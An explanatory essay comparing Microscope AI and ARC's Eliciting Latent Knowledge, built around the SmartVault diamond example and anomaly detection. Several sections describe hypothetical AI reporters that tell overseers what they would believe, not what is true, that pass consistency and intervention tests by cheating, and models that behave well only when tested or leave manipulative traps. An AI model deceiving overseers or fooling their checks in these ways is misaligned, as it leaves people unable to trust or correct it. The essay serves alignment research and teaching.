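# Microscope AI and Eliciting Latent Knowledge: two ways to learn what a model knows

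## What each approach proposes and what knowledge it seeks

Microscope AI and Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) are two ideas from AI safety research about how people might find out what a trained AI model has learned. Microscope AI is a proposal to train a model on data, study its insides, and let people act on what they find, without ever deploying the model as an agent (a system that itself takes actions towards a goal). ELK is the problem of how to train a model to report truthfully what it knows, including where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed it in December 2021. Both start from the observation that a neural network can carry information that never appears in its ordinary output.

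A network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input. A language model asked about the author of a novel computes many activations but outputs only a few words, so most of what it has worked out does not appear in its answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but need not reveal.

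In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between what a model knows and what it says. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks the right answer above wrong ones. For example, if the method ranks a book's true author above eight of ten plausible wrong ones, the score is 0.8. They compared scoring by the probabilities the model gives to words with scoring by a simple classifier that reads the activations. On about 1,700 questions and three open language models, the classifier always ranked answers better, with an average relative gain of 40% (14% for one model, 57% for another). For 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Because the classifier was trained on questions with known answers, the result shows that the information is present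 but not whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that explains a network's behaviour by the features and computations inside it, warns that such classifiers can succeed on activations with no causal link to the output.

### Microscope AI

The idea of microscope AI comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. It reached a wider audience through safety researcher Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which opens with a warning that everything in it is Hubinger's interpretation and may differ from Olah's views. Olah later called the post pretty accurate, credited the term "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata, and traced much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

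In Hubinger's account, researchers first train a predictive model on a large body of data, then inspect it with interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and finally use those insights to decide how to act. Olah complained that people who worry about dangerous agents had largely accepted that advanced AI must consist of agents. Microscope AI was meant as an alternative, although Olah doubted that it could compete.

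Google Translate is a tool because people value it for its output, the translated sentence. A microscope version would instead be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the same network. To take a hypothetical example, a linguist might learn from it how two languages divide up tense or politeness, and could then use that knowledge without the translator. The translations would matter mainly as a sign that the network contains knowledge worth studying. Olah had earlier made a similar point about pictures of a network's internals. He compared them to a telescope, from which we learn something about the instrument and perhaps more about the stars.

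*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the sketch into a more definite proposal. It added the condition that, while training the predictive model, people must also use their tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for ways to bring about some result. They then use what they understand to guide human decisions. The 2019 post had also allowed an automated system to apply the insights. The stricter version is more interesting for safety, since an automated system that acts on the insights looks much like the agent that the microscope was supposed to make unnecessary.

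The term has since come to include ordinary science. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies it to any use of interpretability for discovering knowledge. In one of its examples, researchers used a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find how facial features affect judgments. In another, researchers used a network to find previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict protein expression in immune cells. Both projects gave people a pattern they could state and test elsewhere, but neither was an attempt to do without agents.

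### The SmartVault and its reporter

ARC explains ELK through a story about a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects the diamond with so many sensors and actuators that its owners cannot work out how to operate them all against thieves. The owners build an AI system to do this for them. Its main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one with the best rating.

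Some action sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The footage would still look perfect and earn a high rating. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor and the owners would have to keep competing with their own security system.

The predictor, however, has correctly predicted what a camera will show after tampering stops it from showing the room. It could hardly do this unless its computation accounted for the tampering somewhere. The owners want this latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "knowledge" and consider only clear cases, in which something inside the model tracks the fact and helps the model predict.

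They therefore give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internals and answers questions in plain language. The owners ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, they drop the plan without needing to understand how the theft would have worked.

The reporter needs training too, and people can label only the cases they understand. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering is blatant, and hope that honest answers carry over to hard cases. But at least two quite different reporters would pass this training.

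Christiano and colleagues illustrate how the predictor and the human differ by imagining that each reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country".

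The direct translator is the reporter that the owners want. It starts from the values the predictor has arrived at, checks points in space until it finds the diamond, and looks up which human category covers that spot. Then it answers from the human variable. If the predictor's values place the diamond in a robber's bag, the answer is no, even if the footage looks reassuring. The translation is easy in this example, but it may be very hard when the model's concepts do not match human ones. ARC named this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

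The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the action sequence, and gives that conclusion as its answer. It uses nothing else the predictor computed about the theft.

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 cases, and people judge all of them correctly. Both reporters then answer all 1,000 correctly. The reporters are later given 100 cases of tampering that no person could detect, though the predictor has represented the tampering in each. The direct translator answers all 100 correctly, while the human simulator gets them all wrong because a person watching the footage would believe the diamond was safe.

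Training cannot tell them apart, for a simple reason. It adjusts the reporter so as to lower the loss, which is the average mismatch between the reporter's answers and the human labels:

loss(R) = (1/1,000) × the sum, over all training cases x, of mismatch(R(x), h(x))

Here R(x) is the reporter's answer, h(x) is the label a person gives, and t(x) is the truth. In these cases the direct translator outputs t(x) and the human simulator outputs h(x). In all 1,000 training cases t(x) equals h(x), so the two sums agree term by term and both equal zero. Adding another million cases of the same sort would not change this. The two reporters give different answers only where people are wrong, and people cannot supply correct labels for those cases.

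Adding the 100 hard cases with human labels would make the problem worse, because people would mark them all as safe. The human simulator would then match all 1,100 labels, while the direct translator would match only 1,000. Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour the human simulator. If people mislabel ten of the original cases, the human simulator reproduces the ten errors, while the direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but set labelling errors aside because the problem is already hard without them.

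The proportion of 100 cases in 1,100 understates the danger, because the SmartVault searches for the plan with the best rating rather than drawing plans at random. With a human simulator in place, a plan that fakes a perfect picture passes every check, so the search would tend to find exactly the cases in which the reporter fails.

### General knowledge and facts about a case

ARC restricts the problem further, to what it calls "narrow" ELK. The questions must already make sense to the person who asks them, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. Christiano and colleagues explicitly leave out "explaining novel concepts". If something happens that is beyond human understanding, they accept an answer that attributes it to chance, as long as the model does not report that nothing happened when there was a theft.

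An example from Christiano and colleagues shows how narrow ELK differs from microscope AI. A model represents influenza as caused by viruses, while its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes disease. Narrow ELK does not require the model to teach them about germs, but Christiano and colleagues would like it not to blame miasma when someone has poisoned the guests at a party. They leave the boundaries of this requirement fuzzy. Someone using microscope AI would want to learn the germ theory itself.

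Christiano and colleagues accept this restriction because they think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. They reason that people who stay alive and well, with room to grow wiser, can leave the harder questions to their future selves. They acknowledge that narrow ELK cannot flag subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that slowly changes a person's values, and suggest dealing with it by other means.

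Microscope AI is mostly meant to extract general knowledge, meaning regularities that hold across many inputs and that people can learn and reuse. This knowledge lies mainly in the weights, though researchers usually have to watch activations to find out what the weights do. Narrow ELK is meant to extract plain facts about one situation. The reporter must recover these facts from the activations for that input, and they need not help anyone understand the next one. Microscope AI replaces the agent, while ELK is meant to make a powerful planner safe to use, because Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives to build such planners whatever the risks.

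A protein-folding model is a good test because its ordinary output is already a fact about a case, the shape of one protein. That output doesn't include a general account of how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the field in 2020, does not derive its structures from a compact theory of folding, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a complete mechanistic explanation of its success is still missing. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for part of such an explanation in three folding models. In all three, early layers pass on chemical signals such as electric charge, and later layers build something close to a map of distances. When the researchers altered the activations so that two neighbouring helices appeared to carry opposite charges, the models often folded the region into a hairpin instead.

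This is the kind of knowledge Microscope AI seeks, since it concerns how sequences become shapes in general rather than any single protein. It is less clearly a discovery, because structural biologists already knew that opposite charges help hold hairpins together. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) also treats AlphaFold 2's 93 million weights as an object of study. When Mehta smoothed and shrank the weights, the internal contacts of ubiquitin, a well-studied protein, broke in the order that folding experiments had established. For KaiB, which switches between two folds, the same method did not reveal the second fold, so there may be limits to what the weights contain.

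An ELK question about the same model would concern one prediction, such as whether a particular stretch of a protein is really rigid or the model has predicted a fixed shape for a part that moves. A chemist designing a drug might care a great deal about the answer but learn nothing from it about how proteins fold. Christiano and colleagues use AlphaFold to explain why they do not also ask for that understanding. A model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well cost much more to train than a stronger AlphaFold.

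In the vault example, researchers who studied the predictor with Microscope AI might learn that a quirk of transistors can corrupt a camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. They could use this knowledge to redesign the camera, both in the vault and in other buildings, but it would not tell them whether the plan they are considering exploits the quirk. A truthful reporter would answer that question with a yes or no, without teaching them anything about transistors. The researchers would not need a reporter if they decided never to run the planner. But they would then have to operate the vault themselves using what they had learned from the predictor, and they had built the AI because they could not work the actuators.

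## The problem they share: telling a correct interpretation from a convenient one

Someone has to work out which of the predictor's activations represent the diamond, whether the vault's owners study the predictor themselves or train a reporter to answer questions about it. Christiano and colleagues discuss this overlap at the end of the ELK report, where they compare their problem with mechanistic interpretability, which Microscope AI depends on.

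In the easy case, a single neuron (one unit of the network, with one activation for each input) is active exactly when the predictor represents the diamond as being in the room. A researcher can find it by checking the neurons one at a time. Training can also find it with a regulariser, a penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here the regulariser would penalise reporters that use many activations. Both methods might still pick a neuron that tracks whether a person would *think* the diamond is there, though Christiano and colleagues suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal this.

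In the hard case, whether "the diamond is in the room" is a very complicated function of the activations, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself. A function that complicated can be fitted to give the expected answers whatever the activations mean. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 activations has 1,000 adjustable weights, which are generally enough to reproduce any yes-or-no labels on 1,000 cases, even labels chosen by tossing a coin. A reporter can therefore produce the structure its judges are looking for even if that structure isn't in the activations. A researcher who tries one reading after another until something fits runs the same risk.

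People would have to choose among rival interpretations. Christiano and colleagues expect them to check whether interpretations of different parts of the network agree, and to judge whether a concept was already in the network or was built from scratch in the interpretation. If ARC could fully define these checks, they would work equally well as a loss function for training a reporter and as a method for interpreting networks automatically. This is why Christiano and colleagues call the two approaches "extremely closely related".

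The argument concerns using interpretability to answer ELK's narrow questions, and it only partly applies to Microscope AI. A linguist who misreads a translation network and infers a false rule about tense can check the rule with native speakers. The vault's owners have no similar way to check whether the diamond is still there. But Microscope AI also requires people to verify that the network performs no optimisation, which native speakers can't help them do.

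### Searching for knowledge that people can read

Beth Barnes had linked the two ideas in January 2021, eleven months before the ELK report. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a proposal by Paul Christiano to search directly for an object, called z, that people can understand and that helps them make good predictions. In the simplest version z is a text of instructions. The search looks for the z with the highest score:

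score(z) = log prior(z) + the sum, over all examples (x, y), of log P(y | x, z)

Here prior(z) is how plausible people find z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person relying on z assigns to the correct label y for the input x. People cannot rate every candidate z, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.

In Barnes's example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs happens to stand on snow. Suppose there are 100 photographs and two candidate instructions for labelling them. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The other is to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. With either instruction, a person gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so both score 100 × log₁₀ 0.9 = −4.58 on the data. People find the wolf-like description fairly plausible and give it a prior probability of, say,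 1 in 100, which adds −2. They find the white-pixel rule absurd and give it, say, 1 in 1,000,000, which adds −6. The totals are −6.58 and −10.58, so the search keeps the wolf-like description. People then use it to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and another model learns to imitate their labels.

The whole four-point margin comes from people's sense of what is plausible. That is reassuring when the subject is dogs, but less so when it is an unfamiliar science, where the correct theory may look absurd at first. One reply is that nobody has a better prior, and that people with AI assistance could defer to the network's prior if they came to trust it more.

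Text may also be a poor way to record what a network learns. Barnes doubts that instructions could convey how proteins fold, and suggests that z might instead be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But a note that mislabels the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training photographs as well as a correct note. To catch the error, people would have to notice that the supposed husky detector fires without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. Christiano and colleagues later described this kind of structural check.

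Barnes sees "moderate convergence" between imitative generalisation and Microscope AI. Microscope AI trains a network and then extracts something people can understand, while imitative generalisation searches among understandable things from the start. Both need everything the network has learned to be expressible in a form people can understand. A model asked to explain itself can make a good prediction and attach an unrelated explanation. Imitative generalisation has an advantage here because people must make the predictions using z, so a z that does not help them scores badly.

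### Ontology mismatch

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalisation as a way to give the people who label the vault's footage everything the predictor has learned. The method would search for the change to a person's Bayes net that best helps them predict the video. Ideally, the change would add the physics of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

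The counterexample in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is ontology mismatch, in which the model's concepts do not match human ones. The best network for predicting video may have no variable for the diamond. It might also keep the old names but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. A person who adopted the model's concepts could predict every pixel of the footage and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

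With such a mismatch, a model might reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects, or forecast society without representing anyone's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy cases in which people would not recognise the model's concepts as concepts at all. They are unsure how much this matters, and estimate that it accounts for anywhere from 5% to 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

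Christiano and colleagues do not regard the mismatch as fatal, because people could still examine the net directly. They compare this to receiving the code of our universe from the aliens who simulate it. Working out the rules from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people might match its parts to everyday things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. This is very close to using Microscope AI on the predictor. They are not satisfied with it because they want to say how people would recognise the right match for any net. Without that, they write, they are back where they started.

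### Penalising the convenient answer

Better labels do not solve this problem, so ARC also looked for a regulariser that would favour the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, over the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Training would minimise loss(R) + penalty(R), where R is the reporter. When both reporters have the same loss, training would favour the one with the lower penalty.

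A penalty on complexity could favor the direct translator when the predictor is small, but favor the human simulator as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, which has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only a list of where each human concept sits in the predictor, but that list can get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Suppose the human simulator takes a million numbers to specify, and a translator for a small predictor takes 100,000. If each extra layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and human ones makes the translator ten times longer, then after two layers it takes ten million numbers, and the penalty favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate these layers by imagining counting the people in a room from a description in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules,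 then atoms, then fields.

A penalty on computation time could favor the direct translator, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question. However, if the reasoning in the training cases is easy, the simulator's computation time stays fixed, while the translator's grows if it must consult many of a predictor's 10 trillion variables. Harder cases would help only if they were hard for the simulator and not for the translator. Neither could decipher an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one against a complexity penalty, and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could overcome it.

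The third idea is to penalise answers that are inconsistent across many inputs. In one example, some plans repeatedly access a location in memory, which can help corrupt the camera. People can see that a plan does this but do not know what it leads to. For these plans, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would give each cause a 1% chance, so a human simulator treats the two as equally likely explanations when the footage looks safe. It reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%, but hardly ever both, because either is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and its reports do not show this lack of overlap.

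A more elaborate bad reporter could detect such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need information about where human expectations go wrong, but it might get that from a medium-sized model instead of running the full predictor. If the human model has size N, the medium one 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, cheating could take far less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is "very far from watertight", and some consistency check may still favour the translator.

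In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Many of the proposals in its *ELK prize results* reward the reporter for sensitivity to what is really happening, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter's answers can vary with the predictor's state without describing it. The reporter can use the predictor's activations as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices, to pick one of the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage.

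Researchers often test an interpretation by altering activations and observing the effects, as Lu and colleagues did with protein-folding models. One prize-winning proposal applied this idea to the reporter. It makes the smallest change to the predictor that switches one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later computation, and asks people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. ARC responded with another counterexample, a bad reporter that would pass every test. It could check one part of the predictor for signs of alteration, decode from the alteration which false scenario to assume, and simulate a person reasoning about that scenario.

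These counterexamples generally assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, because ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. They also depend on training the reporter against the test. Lu and colleagues did not train their folding models to pass an interpretability test, so their experiment is much less open to this kind of cheating. Such experiments would be more open to it if developers trained models until the interpretations looked good.

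### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

One critique of ELK argues that even an honest translator is not enough. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond but left the pedestal. A dictionary that translates "diamond" as the predictor's representation of the pedestal makes "the diamond is in the vault" true. A reporter could follow this dictionary faithfully and still mislead people. The reporter is trained only on the teacher's answers, so training favours whatever dictionary makes most of those answers true.

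The critique uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter might therefore predict the teacher's answer and then construct an interpretation of the network that matches it.

The theorem does not quite prove this. It guarantees that some interpretation exists, but not that it uses a particular network's activations or stays the same across inputs. Most scrambled dictionaries will fail if the reporter must use a single short dictionary for thousands of varied cases. A reporter that may write a new dictionary for each case amounts to a human simulator, so the critique adds little to ARC's list of bad reporters. It is a stronger objection to treating agreement with the teacher as evidence about the network when nothing constrains the dictionary.

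The proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts. Trainers would ask it about specific pieces of the network, small and large, and grade its answers against what experts conclude using all their tools. If the reporter learned the experts' methods, it might interpret pieces that no expert had studied, and eventually answer questions about the vault. Experts could also start while the predictor was still small and follow each concept from its first appearance.

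This encourages the reporter to attend to the network's structure, and an expert who can see inside the predictor should be harder to fool than someone watching its footage. But by the critique's own account, the reporter will copy the experts' systematic errors. Just as labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, these errors would favour an expert simulator over a reporter that reads the network correctly. The remedy also requires major advances in interpretability, so ELK would have to wait for the tools of Microscope AI.

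### From reasons for consistency to mechanistic explanations

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues at ARC were most excited about a different approach, though they admitted it was vague. They wanted to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room at minute ten to be there at minute eleven. The direct translator's answers might fit this expectation because two neurons in the predictor represent the two facts and a large weight connects them. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for stories that people find coherent. If ARC could trace these reasons, it could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor.

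By late 2022 this had become an approach that doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why predicted footage shows a diamond, then testing whether that reason still applies to a new plan. The method would rely only on tampering being a distinct mechanism, as ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains.

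The choice between a correct and a convenient interpretation remains, however. "The camera shows whatever is in front of it" is too broad an explanation, because it covers footage of a real diamond and also footage of a photograph held up to the lens. An explanation that is too narrow might cause a false alarm whenever the lighting changes. ARC therefore needed an exact account of what an explanation is. In an interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu of ARC discussed ARC's attempt to formalise heuristic arguments, a kind of mathematical reasoning that yields estimates without proof. ARC hoped to use this work to define a mechanistic anomaly.

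In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, other researchers tried a looser version on language models they had trained to behave normally in some contexts and abnormally in others. Detectors that used the models' internal features identified the abnormal cases well on some tasks but not on others. These detectors looked for unusual activations without a formal explanation of the normal ones, so the mixed result is only weak evidence about ARC's version.

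ARC's working definition of "explanation" is now quite far from the everyday one. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, based on the model's structure and not on the assumption that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. That assumption fails for a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it, so sampling is the wrong method for such a model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with prime factors. Suppose someone tests 1,000 of the numbers below about a billion and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. Sampling suggests that the even group leads by 4% overall. A mechanistic estimator might start from the presumption that the groups are equal and that one number's result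 reveals nothing about another's. It would then estimate that the even group leads by only 40 in a billion, the surplus already found. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects some further structure to explain why.

Microscope AI needs explanations that people can understand, whereas ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it instead, and ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. Such an explanation might make a model safer, but it could not teach people what the model has learned, such as how proteins fold.

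The results so far cover only networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for simple layered networks of this kind. The method calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running the network, and for wide networks it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction and leaves trained networks for later work, which will probably require a record of how training shaped the weights. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient inspection would reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in this way, people who examined only the finished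 network, as Microscope AI proposes, might find nothing.

According to the 2026 post, anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC still presents its work on explanations as the most promising approach to the agenda of the ELK report. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement, its new executive director describes two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which seems very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which has less than an even chance of being true. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts that a search for explanations could divide its limited capacity sensibly among everything it must explain. The case for optimism is that ordinary training succeeds despite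 a similar difficulty. A network cannot memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, but training finds the general rule. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and calls the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability "quite similar" but less likely to succeed.

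## Where they differ: scale and trust

Microscope AI would need close to the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which Olah thought was more feasible than most safety researchers did. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he pictured it as running a compiler backwards to turn a network's weights into code people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would describe the network faithfully. ELK doesn't require people to be able to read the network. The reporter can be as opaque as the predictor, as long as its answers are true. The two approaches therefore run into difficulties at different points as models grow.

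### Whether larger models are easier to read

Olah conjectured that models become harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they grow more powerful. The simplest models, such as linear regression with its single coefficient per input, are easy to read. Somewhat larger models are much harder, and Olah suspected that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, their concepts sharpen and they become easier to read, until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that they become harder to read again, because their concepts are still sharp but no longer human.

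The evidence that interpretability rises as models improve came from image classifiers, where Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The second fall in interpretability was a guess. It would be a problem for Microscope AI, since people would most want to study models that know more than they do, and those are the models it would affect. Protein folding offers some encouragement. Folding models far outperform people at their task, yet Lu and colleagues found electric charge and distance represented inside them, both familiar concepts to chemists. But researchers find familiar concepts more easily than unfamiliar ones, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

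Hubinger thought the second fall occurred only because the person doing the reading was unaided. With an amplified overseer, a person assisted by AI systems, readability might level off or keep rising. Christiano and colleagues were less hopeful. They could recognise only some of the structure inside large language models, and thought that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

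A study by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that even small models can be hard to interpret. The study was never published in full, but in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall Greenblatt's attempt to explain how language models of two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He split each prediction into the contributions of single words, then corrections for combinations of words, and read a lot of web text to make sense of them. He found many small heuristics, some of which depended on details such as capital letters. The only way he could see to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model.

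Such small models would fall in the first trough of Olah's curve, so the study does not refute it. But Greenblatt has the impression that bigger models mostly don't make things better. He also picked "is" and "was" because choosing between them matters a lot to a model's performance. He argues that interpretability researchers tend to pick behaviours that will be easy to explain, and then find one of many mechanisms.

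### Hubinger's four tests

Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release. He had not quite given up hope that machine learning researchers would come to value understanding over benchmark scores. Hubinger adds in his post that a coalition with good tools and a long lead over its rivals might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time.

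In 2020 Hubinger assessed Microscope AI on four criteria. One was outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that truly pursued its training objective. The objective in Microscope AI is accurate prediction, and Christiano had argued that a theoretically perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. Hubinger therefore thinks that Microscope AI probably fails this test in the limit. He adds that the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, and that real predictors could be completely fine.

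Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. With Microscope AI, people try to train a model that pursues no objective, and they stop if their tools detect any optimisation. Hubinger doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish modelling the world from optimising. A world model that can identify the best action for some agent probably has to search for that action. A network that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move, for instance, would do better if it searched for good moves. A strict ban on optimisation might therefore exclude many of the predictors most worth studying.

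Hubinger's other two criteria concern competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether developers with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Training powerful predictors already looked affordable in 2020, so the uncertainty is how many resources it would take to extract what they have learned.

Performance competitiveness is whether the result can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do, and Hubinger calls this perhaps the biggest question mark. Better human understanding will not give a robot fine motor control, and hiring people to make many small decisions would still cost too much. Better understanding could help people make a few important decisions, such as how to run a company or direct AI research. Using a human decision-maker in those cases adds little to the cost, and some customers might even pay extra for it.

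### The price of understanding

To illustrate how much work extraction could take, suppose a network has ten million features, each a pattern of activations that stands for one concept, and a researcher needs ten minutes to work out what each feature means. Interpreting them all would take 100 million minutes, or about 1.67 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 830 person-years.

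A large company could afford this for an important model, though the model might become obsolete before the work was finished. But a list of features doesn't show how the features work together. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs. If only one pair in a million matters, and each of those takes ten minutes to study, the researchers would need about 4,200 more person-years.

AI assistants could do most of the inspecting. If people check only one feature in a hundred, their share of the first task shrinks to about eight person-years, but they have to trust the assistants about the other 99. An assistant that reads activations and describes them in plain language is doing the job of the reporter in ELK. Microscope AI would then face a version of the ELK problem, because training might teach the assistant to write whatever descriptions people find convincing.

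It is an easier version in one respect, because a description of a feature implies when the feature should be active, and people can test this by running the network on new inputs. The test works well for a feature that responds to text about batteries, but it helps much less when the feature stands for something people have no concept of.

Christiano and colleagues also considered AI assistants, and made the generous assumption that honest assistants would help people "do science". This covers every ordinary way of improving one's understanding of the world, including reading, argument and experiment. The people who label the vault's footage could then recognise much subtler tampering.

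ARC's counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. These adjustments need not correspond to any step a person could follow, so people may need far more computation to acquire the same knowledge. ARC requires that a solution to ELK add only a little to the computation needed to train the AI without it.

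Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and ARC allows five more. If teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 300 units, five units would cover only a small fraction of that teaching. A bad reporter could then reason as well as possible with the concepts people have learned so far. It would pass every check they could devise and still miss a theft that exploits something they haven't learned.

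Christiano and colleagues claim only that gradient descent can plausibly learn things that groups of people cannot. They would accept a good argument to the contrary, but do not see how to make one. Greenblatt's experience supports their claim to some extent, since he studied a tiny model at length and still could not write down everything it had learned.

This argument counts more against Microscope AI's competitiveness than against its ability to produce knowledge. People with a finished network can examine it instead of rediscovering its contents through ordinary science. Even if examining the network cost ten times as much as training it, anyone willing to pay could get the knowledge. A partial reading can be valuable too. A chemist who learns one new rule of protein folding has gained something, even if a thousand other rules stay hidden.

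The effort of interpreting a network becomes a decisive disadvantage when a competitor can skip it and run the same network as an agent. ARC worries about this situation, so it insists on a solution that adds little overhead. Microscope AI would need either a developer with a long lead or an agreement among developers not to race.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a related objection about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out edge cases, where risks often arise. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to certify that a network performs no optimisation, because the explanation might leave out the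 optimiser. It is less serious for anyone who wants to learn from a network, since scientific laws are useful even though they omit most of the detail.

### Trusting a model that never acts

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes gives two reasons to think Microscope AI is safe. People don't have to deploy anything resembling an agent. They can also inspect and understand everything before they use it, so they will not unknowingly rely on a concept that generalises badly or a part of the network that contains an optimiser.

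A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post argued that the main safety feature is instead that the model does not consider the effects of its own output. A system that ignores those effects has no basis for choosing an output in order to manipulate or deceive anyone. Agents can't have this property, because even a robot vacuum cleaner has to model what its motors will do to the floor. A model trained only to predict might have it, if people separately build the interface for reading the model and keep that interface out of training. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from "myopia", his term for choosing outputs by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences.

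Neither of them was sure that training a model only to predict is safe. The commenter had once half-joked about training the model in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging out the computer to inspect it. Even then, a misaligned model might have left manipulative traps on the hard drive.

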